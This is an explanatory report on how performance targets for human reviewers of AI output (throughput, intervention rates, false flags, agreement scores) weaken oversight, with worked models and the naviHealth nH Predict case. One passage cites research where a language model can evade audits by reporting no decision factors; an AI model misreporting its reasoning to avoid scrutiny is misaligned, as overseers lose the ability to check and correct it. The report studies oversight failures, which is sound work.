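# When oversight metrics reward reviewers for agreeing with the model

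## Human review of AI output and the numbers used to manage it

In human review of AI output, a person called the reviewer checks what an AI system produces and decides whether to let it stand. Radiologists check the findings of image-reading software, content moderators check posts that a classifier has marked as hate speech, and programmers check the commands that a coding agent proposes to run. An intervention is a decision to change an output, reject it or escalate it to someone more senior. The intervention rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change, reject or escalate.

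Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce risk, and would judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe.

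How well reviewers catch the model's errors is hard to observe in any given week, so organisations tend to manage reviewers by figures that are easier to observe, such as how many items each reviewer clears in an hour, how many outputs reviewers change, and how many of those changes turn out to be mistaken. A reviewer can improve all of these figures by agreeing with the model more often, whether or not the model is right.

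### How organisations arrange the work

In some arrangements, nothing takes effect until a reviewer approves it. A radiologist signs off a report before it reaches the patient's doctor. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each action. That month, Anthropic began moving subscribers to an automated check.

In other cases, the system acts and the reviewer watches, stepping in when something goes wrong. People move between approving each step and monitoring in this way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users.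 They had switched from approving each step to monitoring, so a count of approvals alone would have understated how much they were overseeing. Monitoring can also cover many outputs together, as when a developer looks at weeks of results to see whether the model is getting worse.

The third arrangement belongs to data labelling. A model proposes a label for each item (a pre-label), and a reviewer, here called an annotator, confirms or corrects it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, built an experiment around a typical task. They showed each annotator a table from a company report together with a greenhouse-gas figure that the AI had supposedly read from it, and asked whether the figure was correct. (The researchers had in fact prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.)

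Organisations often reuse review decisions as training labels. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that these can include the decisions of people who are only supervising an agent as it works. If a reviewer accepts a wrong output, it may then enter the next model's training data labelled as correct.

### Misses and false flags

Whatever the arrangement, an output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or intervenes. That gives four possible results.

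| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Correct acceptance | Miss |
| **Reviewer intervenes** | False flag | Catch |

A miss is a wrong output that the reviewer accepts. A false flag is a right output that the reviewer changes or rejects. Beck and colleagues use the same table and call the two mistakes undercorrection and overcorrection. They measure each against a different total:

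- miss rate = misses ÷ all wrong outputs
- false-flag rate = false flags ÷ all right outputs
- overall accuracy = (correct acceptances + catches) ÷ all outputs

The separate totals matter because wrong outputs are usually the minority. Missing ten of 50 wrong outputs is a serious failure of review, while falsely flagging ten of 950 right ones is a minor nuisance, but both reduce overall accuracy by the same amount.

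Dashboards often label false flags "false positives", which can cause confusion in fields where the model itself raises alarms. If software reports a haemorrhage on a scan where there is none, a hospital would call this a false positive by the software. In the table above, it is a wrong output, and if the radiologist accepts it, the result is a miss.

Counting misses and false flags also requires a right answer that somebody could establish with enough time, and much professional work has none. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, participants chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is strong evidence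 of influence, but nobody can sort those choices into misses and correct acceptances, because both options were reasonable.

### Throughput, interventions and false flags as targets

The managers who set the usual targets have decent reasons for each one, and a critic who ignores those reasons will struggle to persuade them.

Throughput, the number of items reviewed per hour, is partly a matter of money. Organisations adopt pre-labels because they speed up annotation, which Beck and colleagues describe as now taking days instead of weeks. Slow review can also cause harm. In their example of software that looks for bleeding on head scans, Gaube and colleagues list both delayed diagnosis and missed findings as risks.

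Approvals per hour can also protect reviewers from overload if it is treated as a maximum rather than the minimum that a productivity quota sets. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking it together with the age of the queue, the time spent on each item and the rates of escalation and override, to find the point at which reviewers have too much to do. Past that point, they recommend that the organisation slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

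Reviewers should intervene less as a model improves, since they should find less to change. Anthropic reports that from August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions is good news because the success rate rose; otherwise, it could have meant that staff had stopped checking the agent's work.

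Review also takes people's time, and similar models can differ in how much of it they require. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. These are shares reviewed, not shares changed, but a buyer would have the same reason to want the lower number. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises organisations to check how often reviewers reject and correct outputs, but adds that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of desirable oversight.

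Each false flag replaces or delays something correct. It can lead to unnecessary treatment on the head scans, and it takes down a legitimate post in moderation. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard for oversight requires it to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

So none of the targets is foolish, but a reviewer who immediately accepted every output without reading any would meet all of them perfectly. Few reviewers go that far, but when objecting has worse consequences for a reviewer than accepting, the reviewer will want stronger grounds before objecting.

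### Automation bias and deference to a target

Reviewers also let errors through when they have no target or other incentive to agree with the model. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice. Mitchell and colleagues describe two related effects. People who see the system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it (anchoring), and people who face repeated approval requests gradually stop looking closely at what they approve (approval fatigue).

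Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and, once in each session, swapped an ordinary permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The swapped command is a seeded error, meaning a wrong output with a known right answer, placed among real items to see whether reviewers catch it. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

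The company describes no quota and no reward for agreeing. It has an interest in the result, since it published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no code of their own to lose. Both are reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure would hold elsewhere, but they explain the decline over a session less well. In ordinary use, people did not approve everything either. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans.

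Deference means accepting an output without doing the checks the reviewer would otherwise have done, or against the reviewer's own judgement. Automation bias can cause it, and so can a performance target. Suppose three people review insurance claims in which the model has got the amount wrong. The first trusts the model, glances at the amount and misses the error. The second notices the error but accepts the amount because her objections last month put her at the bottom of the team's table. The third is also responding to the target when he decides that reading the file properly is not worth falling behind for, even though he never finds the error.

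All three leave the same entry in the log, but they need different remedies. Practice on examples with known errors could help the first reviewer but not the second, who had already seen the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats these two problems separately in its conditions for oversight. Under competence, it lists training that includes cases where the system is wrong. Under authority, it lists the ability to override the system without a career penalty under a throughput metric.

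In a working team, reviewers' biases and their performance targets interact. Beck and colleagues cite research in which anchoring grew stronger when people had less time to decide, so a speed target can worsen an existing bias.

### An example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Its manager then sets targets for speed, interventions and false flags, and the team reviews another 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are again wrong. The model's error rate is the same in both batches. All the numbers here are invented.

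| | Before the targets | After the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 40 | 25 |
| Misses | 10 | 25 |
| False flags | 95 | 16 |
| Right outputs accepted | 855 | 934 |
| Interventions | 135 | 41 |
| Overall accuracy | 89.5% | 95.9% |

Reviewers now miss half of all wrong outputs, up from one in five. The manager still has reason to be pleased, because interventions have fallen by more than two thirds, false flags have nearly vanished, and overall accuracy is up by 6.4 points.

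Accuracy still rises because 950 of the 1,000 outputs are right, so there are far more chances for false flags than for misses. The team made 79 fewer false flags and 15 more misses, and the accuracy formula weights both equally. A reviewer who accepted every output would score 95.0%, well above the team's score when it was catching 40 of the 50 errors.

The change avoids 79 false flags but adds 15 misses, so the team is worse off if a miss does more than about 5.3 times as much harm as a false flag. A missed typo in a product description may well do less harm than that. If the misses are brain bleeds, the manager has made a bad trade and probably does not know it.

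An ordinary dashboard would show all of this except the misses. The review software counts interventions as they happen, and whoever supplies the corrected value or rules on the escalation finds out whether the reviewer was right to intervene. Those findings separate the 135 interventions into 40 catches and 95 false flags.

Once a reviewer accepts an output, the item is closed and nobody has a reason to reopen it. Errors the reviewer missed have the same status in the log as correct outputs. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues more generally that overreliance stays hidden because the system's failures are plausible and intermittent, and often nobody verifies them independently. Some missed errors surface later as a complaint or an accident, usually long after the week's figures have gone out.

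The accuracy figure on such a dashboard is also slightly off, because true accuracy depends on the misses. A dashboard that counts every accepted output as right would show 90.5% before the targets and 98.4% after. It overstates accuracy by exactly the share of outputs that are misses, so the error grows from 1.0 to 2.5 points while the displayed number improves. To estimate the number of misses, someone has to carefully check a random sample of the accepted outputs, a procedure called an approval audit in this report. After the targets, 25 of the 959 accepted outputs are misses, so a sample of 100 would turn up two or three.

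## How each target changes a reviewer's decision to object

A claims reviewer who spots a wrong amount and accepts it anyway may be choosing sensibly, given what her employer counts against her. A short calculation shows when. It needs five quantities:

- p, the chance, in her judgement, that the output is wrong
- a, the chance that somebody discovers a miss
- M, the penalty she pays for a discovered miss
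- F, the penalty she pays for a false flag
- K, the cost to her of intervening at all, whether or not she is right

If she accepts the output, she loses something only when it is wrong and somebody finds out, so her expected cost is p × a × M. If she objects, she pays K for certain and also pays F if the output was right after all, which comes to K + (1 − p) × F. Objecting is cheaper when

K + (1 − p)F < paM

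Collecting the terms in p gives K + F < p(F + aM), so she should object only if

**p > (F + K) / (F + aM)**

The right-hand side is her threshold, which is how likely an error must be before objecting is worth it to her. If M is 10, F is 1 and K is 0.2, in points off a bonus, the threshold depends heavily on how many misses are discovered.

| Share of misses discovered | Threshold with K = 0.2 | Threshold with K = 0.6 |
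|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 15% |
| 50% | 20% | 27% |
| 20% | 40% | 53% |
| 10% | 60% | 80% |
| 5% | 80% | 107% |

The last figure, 107%, is above 100% because when 5% of misses come to light, she loses 0.5 points on average by accepting an output she knows is wrong and 0.6 by objecting to it. She therefore accepts outputs even when she is certain they are wrong.

A wrong payment harms the customer whether or not anyone traces it to the reviewer. If M and F are proportional to the real harms, her employer would therefore want her to object whenever she thinks the chance of error is above 11%, as she would if every miss were discovered. With a threshold of 80%, she lets through every output that she thinks has between an 11% and an 80% chance of being wrong.

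Only the product of a and M matters here, so the employer could in theory get back to 11% by leaving discovery at 5% and raising the penalty to 200. In practice, that would ruin the few reviewers whose misses are discovered, even though their colleagues make the same mistakes just as often.

Economists have reached the same threshold in other ways. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model judges and doctors for whom a mistake is worse if it went against an algorithm's advice. In one extension, they add a fixed penalty for any departure from the advice and find that people may then follow advice they know for certain is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess consider this less realistic as psychology, but a fair description of an organisation that penalises people for deviating, whatever the outcome.

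*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI auditor that checks another AI's answers. The paper's condition for when auditing is worthwhile rearranges into the formula above, with a reward for each catch in place of aM. This substitution is useful because somebody normally rules on an objection, so a reward for catches would reach the reviewer far more reliably than a penalty for misses does.

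### Whether to look at all

So far we have taken p as given, but it depends on how hard the reviewer looked. If she has not opened the file, her p is the AI's general error rate, q. With 50 wrong outputs in 1,000, q is 5%. That is below even the 11% threshold, so she accepts any output she has not looked at.

Let t be the cost to her of a proper look, and suppose that a proper look settles the matter. She gains only on the wrong outputs, where she swaps an expected penalty of aM for the cost K of objecting. Looking pays when

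**q(aM − K) > t**

With q at 5% and every miss discovered, she would spend up to 0.49 points' worth of effort on each output. If 5% of misses are discovered, she would spend up to 0.015, about 97% less. Rare discovery therefore weakens the incentive to look even more than the incentive to object. If reviewers respond to incentives in this way, a manager should expect to find many unread files for each error that somebody noticed and suppressed. (With K at 0.6, the bracket turns negative and looking is worth nothing to her, however quick it is.)

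An hourly quota affects the reviewer's decision to object through t. While she spends ten minutes on a difficult file, she clears nothing else, so the same careful review is a greater burden on her under a quota than without one.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, compares the time a reviewer spends checking with the time it saves. He treats checking as a search in which an error, if there is one, takes five minutes to find on average. Repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. Checking then saves time only if the AI gets more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts wrong. By his formula, a reviewer should spend nearly nine minutes checking each draft from an AI that gets 5% wrong.

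His worker cares about all 600 minutes. If a reviewer expects to answer for only 5% of her misses, she cares about only 30 minutes, and the break-even error rate rises to 5 ÷ (30 − 10), or 25%. She should then spend no time on the same drafts.

Lijo tested the theory on an AI reviewer that checked figures in short company briefs. When he told it the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, though it tended to check everything or nothing. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. This was an easy test for a theory about weighing costs, because the prompt stated the costs explicitly, and the results are weak evidence about people.

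*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. It describes a reviewer who skims a code change as "making a cost-benefit decision". It also warns that nearly all such evidence predates agents that work for long stretches, and that researchers have rarely tested whether it applies to such agents.

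A more accurate AI makes the problem worse because q falls. If errors become half as common, the expected gain from each check halves, and aM − K would have to double to keep the reviewer checking. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative reports a similar result from Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rare.

### What each target changes

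The usual targets act on different parts of the calculation.

| Target | What it raises | Effect on the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Items per hour | t, and K | She looks less, and loses time whenever she objects |
| A falling intervention rate | K | She pays for every objection, including correct ones |
| A low false-flag count | F | She needs to be surer before she objects |

A throughput target raises K because accepting usually takes one click, while objecting may mean giving a reason, finding the right value and answering a query the next day. All of that time reduces the number of items the reviewer completes per hour.

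The same target favours reviewers who trust the AI too much. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but there is a net loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. These figures apply when the AI gets more than about 8.5% of drafts wrong. On a chart of items per hour, this worker is hard to tell from a skilled one.

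A target for false flags does harm when the reviewer is unsure. With 5% of misses discovered and K at 0.2, tripling F from 1 to 3 raises the threshold for objecting from 80% to 91%. No increase in F will deter a reviewer who is certain of an error, provided that K is below aM and that whoever rules on her objection gets it right. An intervention-rate target can deter her, because it counts correct objections against her as well as incorrect ones.

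The proviso about rulings matters in practice. Suppose the person who rules on objections sides with the AI wrongly in one case out of ten. A reviewer who is certain of an error then expects to lose K plus a tenth of F if she objects. If F is 4, she expects to lose 0.6 points by objecting and 0.5 by accepting, so she doesn't object.

Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. They list a lack of incentives, time, evidence and authority among the causes. A threshold above 100% is an extreme case, since the reviewer may have the skill and formal power to object and still be worse off for objecting.

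### Why objections get checked and approvals do not

None of these targets sets the chance of discovery, a, yet a accounts for the difference between 11% and 80% in the example. The chance of discovery is low because an approval closes the item, whereas somebody has to settle an objection before the work can continue.

Public officials face a similar imbalance. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an official who decides whether someone gets a benefit. Superiors investigate mainly when somebody complains. People who are wrongly refused a benefit complain, but people who wrongly receive one stay quiet. The official can therefore avoid scrutiny by granting benefits even when they should be refused.

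The chance that a reviewer is caught approving an AI's error likewise depends on whom the error hurts. A claimant will probably write in if the AI has set her insurance payment too low, but probably not if it has set the payment too high, so a reviewer who approves an overpayment is fairly safe. McLaughlin and Spiess point to errors that can never surface, such as turning down a good applicant, because the manager does not see how well that person would have worked.

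Los Angeles offers a clear test of what happens when only one kind of decision is scrutinized. In 1998, after a scandal over crimes by an anti-gang squad, the city's police department began to investigate every complaint against an officer. An officer who made an arrest risked a complaint from the suspect, while one who drove past rarely risked anything. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) finds that arrests per crime fell 40% by 2002. Late that year the department let commanders dismiss complaints they thought frivolous, and by 2006 the arrest rate had returned to its original level.

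The rate barely changed at the county sheriff's department, which the changes did not cover. The fall was somewhat larger for drugs and prostitution, where there is usually no victim to report that an officer failed to act. Policing is very different from working through a review queue, and some of the lost arrests may have involved force that officers should not have used. Still, officers made fewer arrests when scrutiny increased and more when it eased, which is hard to explain by a general loss of morale.

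Prendergast's 2003 paper recommends that superiors investigate more of the cases in which nobody complained than correcting mistakes alone would require, and that they let some complaints go. The extra checks make giving in less attractive to the official. In a review programme, the equivalent is an audit of approvals.

Rewarding reviewers for every objection instead, right or wrong, would probably produce many worthless objections. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem with a language model that reports which factors influenced its decision, where auditors mostly check the factors it rates as important. The model can best avoid scrutiny by listing no factors. A bonus for each reported factor removes that advantage but rewards the model for reporting factors that had no influence. The paper's remedy is a minimum amount of auditing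 that does not depend on the report.

### How targets tighten from one period to the next

The right target for interventions depends on how many outputs are wrong, which a manager does not know unless she checks the approvals. Last quarter's intervention rate is available and sounds reasonable, so she asks the team to match it or improve on it slightly.

If the manager of the team that made 135 interventions per 1,000 outputs asks for 10% fewer each quarter, the target falls to about 122, then 109, then 98. If reviewers drop their least certain objections first, the early cuts may well be an improvement, since most of the 135 were false flags. After ten quarters the target is 47. The AI still makes 50 errors per 1,000 outputs, so to meet it even a perfect reviewer would have to accept three errors.

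A gentler rule can also become stricter over time. Suppose five reviewers intervene on 6%, 10%, 13%, 16% and 22% of outputs, and their manager asks only that nobody exceed the team average, which is 13.4%. The two reviewers above the average lower their rates to match it, which reduces the average to 11.2%. Three reviewers are now above the average, and when they lower their rates to match, it falls to 9.9%. If this continues, everyone ends up close to 6%, the rate of the reviewer who objected least at the start. Nobody decided that 6% was correct, and that reviewer may have been the best on the team or may have stopped reading the outputs.

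Real teams will not follow this arithmetic exactly. Reviewers who see that a low intervention rate this quarter becomes the limit for the next have a reason to keep the rate up, perhaps by raising a few trivial objections in the final week. That slows the decline without catching any more errors. A falling target may be about right if the AI is improving, but the target falls at the same speed when the AI is not improving, and the manager then reads the lower intervention rate as evidence of improvement.

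Reid and colleagues would also track the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. That share should fall if reviewers are meeting the target by letting errors through.

### Scoring reviewers by agreement

Some organisations judge reviewers by how often they agree with a supervisor or colleagues. A second person then looks at accepted outputs too, which seems to fix the shortage of checks on approvals. The measure works badly if that person has seen the same AI answer.

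*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why workers conform even when the firm wants their honest opinion. As the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* describes the model, a boss needs to estimate some number, and an employee can estimate it more accurately by working harder. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own and wants to reward effort, but nobody will ever learn the true number. She can only pay the employee according to how close his estimate is to hers or to his colleagues'.

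Rewarding an employee for giving an answer close to his boss's encourages him to work, because two people who each study a problem tend to reach similar answers. But he can also earn the reward by finding out what she thinks and moving his answer towards it. Any effort he spends guessing her opinion is wasted from her point of view, and his answer contains less of what he knows.

In Prendergast's model, the employee has to find out what the boss believes, but in AI review, the reviewer and the supervisor both see the AI's answer, which is a good guess at what the supervisor will say. Suppose a supervisor who sees that answer would catch a particular error 40% of the time. A reviewer who is certain of the error has a 40% chance of matching her if he objects and a 60% chance if he accepts. He scores better by accepting, even though both of them want the right answer. If the supervisor judged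 the item without seeing the AI's answer, copying that answer would match her much less often.

The blog post objects that a boss in Prendergast's theory should hide her opinion until the last moment, yet bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. One explanation it offers is that the boss's own boss judges her by whether her staff agree with her. This is speculation, but it fits a team leader whose superiors treat a low rate of disagreement with the AI as a sign of good management.

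Economists disagree about how hard it is to reward effort without discouraging honesty. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to drop incentive pay entirely to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can get both full effort and truthful reports. Even if they are right, a simple agreement score is not such a contract. Ranking reviewers against each other is not a safe alternative, because Cummins and Nyman (2013) show that competition between employees can also produce yes-men. In their model, paying employees on individual contracts reduces the problem.

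### What pushes reviewers the other way

The calculation assumes that the reviewer cares only about penalties, which isn't true of most people. In a national survey reported in *Shirking and Motivations in Firms* (Minkler, 2002), 82.7% of respondents said they would very likely keep an agreement to work hard even if their employer could hardly monitor them. They ranked moral reasons as their strongest motivation and positive incentives below peer pressure.

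Surveys may overstate people's sense of duty, but even a modest one greatly lowers the threshold for objecting. Suppose a reviewer feels guilt worth 2 points whenever she lets an error through, whether or not anyone discovers it. With 5% of misses discovered and K at 0.2, her threshold falls from 80% to 1.2 ÷ 3.5, or 34%. This may be why review works at all in places where nobody audits approvals. Her duty is less clear when her employer has set the quota, since a reviewer who clears 60 items an hour could reasonably think she is doing what she agreed to do.

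Fear of a disaster also lowers the threshold. A missed brain bleed carries a far larger penalty than a missed typo and is far more likely to be discovered. With a penalty M of 100 and a 90% chance of discovery, the threshold is about 1.3%, so even slight doubt leads the reviewer to object. The same person may object too often in frightening cases and too rarely in dull ones.

Fear of blame can also discourage reviewers from objecting. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that people are criticised more for a bad outcome when they went against a recommendation, especially if they took the riskier course. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against an algorithm's advice may annoy an insurer, but a judge who releases a defendant against such advice faces much more criticism if the defendant commits a new crime. On their account, reviewers would be most reluctant to object when the AI is too cautious,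 for example when it recommends blocking a harmless post.

Distrust of AI changes p rather than the threshold. A reviewer who believes that 30% of outputs are wrong, when the true figure is 5%, may object without good reason. This is wasteful, but Lijo calculates that underestimating the AI wastes less time than overestimating it. In his example, a reviewer loses about 7 minutes per task by believing the AI is ten times worse than it is, and 33.5 minutes by believing it is ten times better.

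A high threshold doesn't prove that targets are to blame, because loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains, can have the same effect. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this can happen if people take the AI's answer as their starting point. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would act as if F had doubled, even without a target.

A high threshold is sometimes correct. If a false flag does five times as much harm as a miss, and somebody discovers every miss, then F might be 5 and M might be 1. With K at 0.2, the reviewer should object only when she is at least about 87% sure. A moderator deciding whether to take down an emergency service's flood warning is arguably in that position. McLaughlin and Spiess add that when reviewers and their organisation already weigh mistakes differently, a pull towards the AI's answer can improve decisions.

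To judge a reviewer's threshold for objecting, an organisation has to decide how much harm each kind of mistake does, work out what threshold follows from that, and compare it with the one she uses. It also has to separate her threshold from her ability to spot errors, which signal detection measures are designed to do.

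## Workplaces where staff were judged against the algorithm

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages nursing-home stays for older Americans on Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance. When a patient leaves hospital for rehabilitation, naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares the patient with a database of six million others and projects a length of stay, such as 17 days. A care coordinator, typically a nurse or therapist, follows the patient's progress. Only a company physician can end payment, but the coordinator decides whether to press for more days or recommend that payment stop.

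The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints the 2023 stories in which Casey Ross and Bob Herman, of the health news site STAT, reported how naviHealth judged its coordinators. Internal documents set a goal for 2022 of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the projected days. For 2023 the goal was less than 1%. If nH Predict gave ten patients 100 days between them, they could stay no more than 101 days in total for the coordinator to meet it. (The new target may not have been three times as strict. The 2023 document counted patients who left unusually early, which makes the average easier to hit, and the 2022 document did not mention them.)

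Coordinators intervened by keeping a patient past the projected date, and every extra day counted against them whether or not the patient needed it. One complicated case could therefore greatly worsen a coordinator's results. A nursing-home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient whom nH Predict expected to leave after 13.2 days, although the patient's prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. Under a 1% target, those 16 days would use up the allowance for 1,600 projected days, or about 94 patients with 17-day stays.

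A coordinator can also miss the target by chance. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, but individual stays vary around its projections with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). A coordinator with 27 patients at a time, each expected to stay 17 days, would handle about 48 patients a month and 580 a year. Even if she made every decision correctly, she would miss the 1% target in about 44% of months and 30% of years. These variations nearly cancel out over the whole company, so executives could learn something about the projections from a company-wide gap of 1%, but they would learn very little about one coordinator from the same gap in her results.

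### What happened to coordinators who missed the target

Former coordinators told STAT that they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for failing to meet her performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case does not show whether she would have been fired for missing the length-of-stay target alone.

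Some staff objected anyway. In internal messages from 2021, before the earliest reported target, coordinators complained that physicians were cutting off payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." Managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining. Former coordinators said that by 2023 the company turned down most of the extension requests they dared to make. Yet a company presentation showed that one group of coordinators met the 1% target early that year but went over it in the summer, so the pressure did not produce complete compliance.

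The company also gave coordinators little time to build a case against a projection. One coordinator, who had 27 patients and had 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly. A training document suggested asking nurses who argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes.

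When a patient appealed, managers wanted to know what had gone wrong, because an appeal typically added several days to the stay. An appeal is also one of the few ways to discover that a projection was too short, but if the former coordinators' account is correct, their managers treated an appeal as a failure to prepare the patient to leave. A coordinator who expected an appeal then had a reason to prepare the family better for the discharge date, but little reason to question it.

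STAT's evidence about the target is unusually good because it comes from performance documents. Its November story relies on three former employees, two of them anonymous, for the consequences. None of this evidence establishes how many patients left too soon. Nursing homes had for decades made money by keeping patients longer than necessary. Several former employees considered nH Predict useful and objected only to how managers applied it. One supported its use because patients generally want to go home and face fewer infections there. Some of the extensions that coordinators gave up on would have been unnecessary.

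### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth told STAT that it was false to say naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care." It said that physicians decide on denials using Medicare's criteria, and that the 1% figure is one of several performance measures and is based on company-wide data. It also said that if a coordinator missed the figure, supervisors would look into why.

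UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "data-driven care support tool" and says that a coordinator may approve further care but may not deny it. If she can't tell whether the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to a physician for an individual review. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians.

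That is relevant to the charge that software denied claims without a doctor, but much less so to the charge about targets. By the company's own description, a case does not reach a physician if the coordinator approves more days, and the target discouraged coordinators from doing that. The former coordinators describe less freedom than the company does. They say they asked for extensions and were refused. In both accounts, the physician sees a case after someone with a length-of-stay target has worked on it.

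There is also some evidence that physicians used the projections in their reasoning. In 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, nH Predict projected that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. According to records that STAT obtained, a naviHealth physician cited that number when arguing that she no longer qualified for care. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative." This is one case, but it is difficult to reconcile with the claim that the tool plays no part in coverage decisions.

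### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth in late 2026

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to a September newsletter by Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

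In February 2025 a judge dismissed several of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court could decide that without ruling on whether a 1% target is an acceptable way to manage people. UnitedHealth then asked to begin with evidence on the named patients alone, but the court refused, Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

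The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, is the most important ruling so far for understanding the target. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and physicians. UnitedHealth had argued that the request was too broad and that disciplinary records needed a stronger justification. The judge agreed that the plaintiffs could not have every naviHealth employee's disciplinary records, but considered those of people who make care recommendations directly relevant. Records from before and after UnitedHealth adopted nH Predict in July 2019 could show whether managers penalised extensions, a question that interviews with a few former employees cannot settle.

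The same order cites an October 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But UnitedHealth adopted the software together with naviHealth's staff and procedures, and the earliest target that STAT reported dates from 2022. We therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from the target, or even from the software.

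By autumn 2026, no court had decided whether the allegations were true. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Both dates may be pushed back. At a hearing on 1 September, recorded in the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), the judge let UnitedHealth amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines.

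### Where the 90% error rate comes from

The 90% error rate that news stories and social media posts often give for nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs. They allege that about 90% of denials were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

If naviHealth issued 100,000 denials and these percentages are right, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody has examined the other 99,800, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anything from 0.2% to nearly 100%. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials, but some patients with strong cases will have been too ill to appeal.

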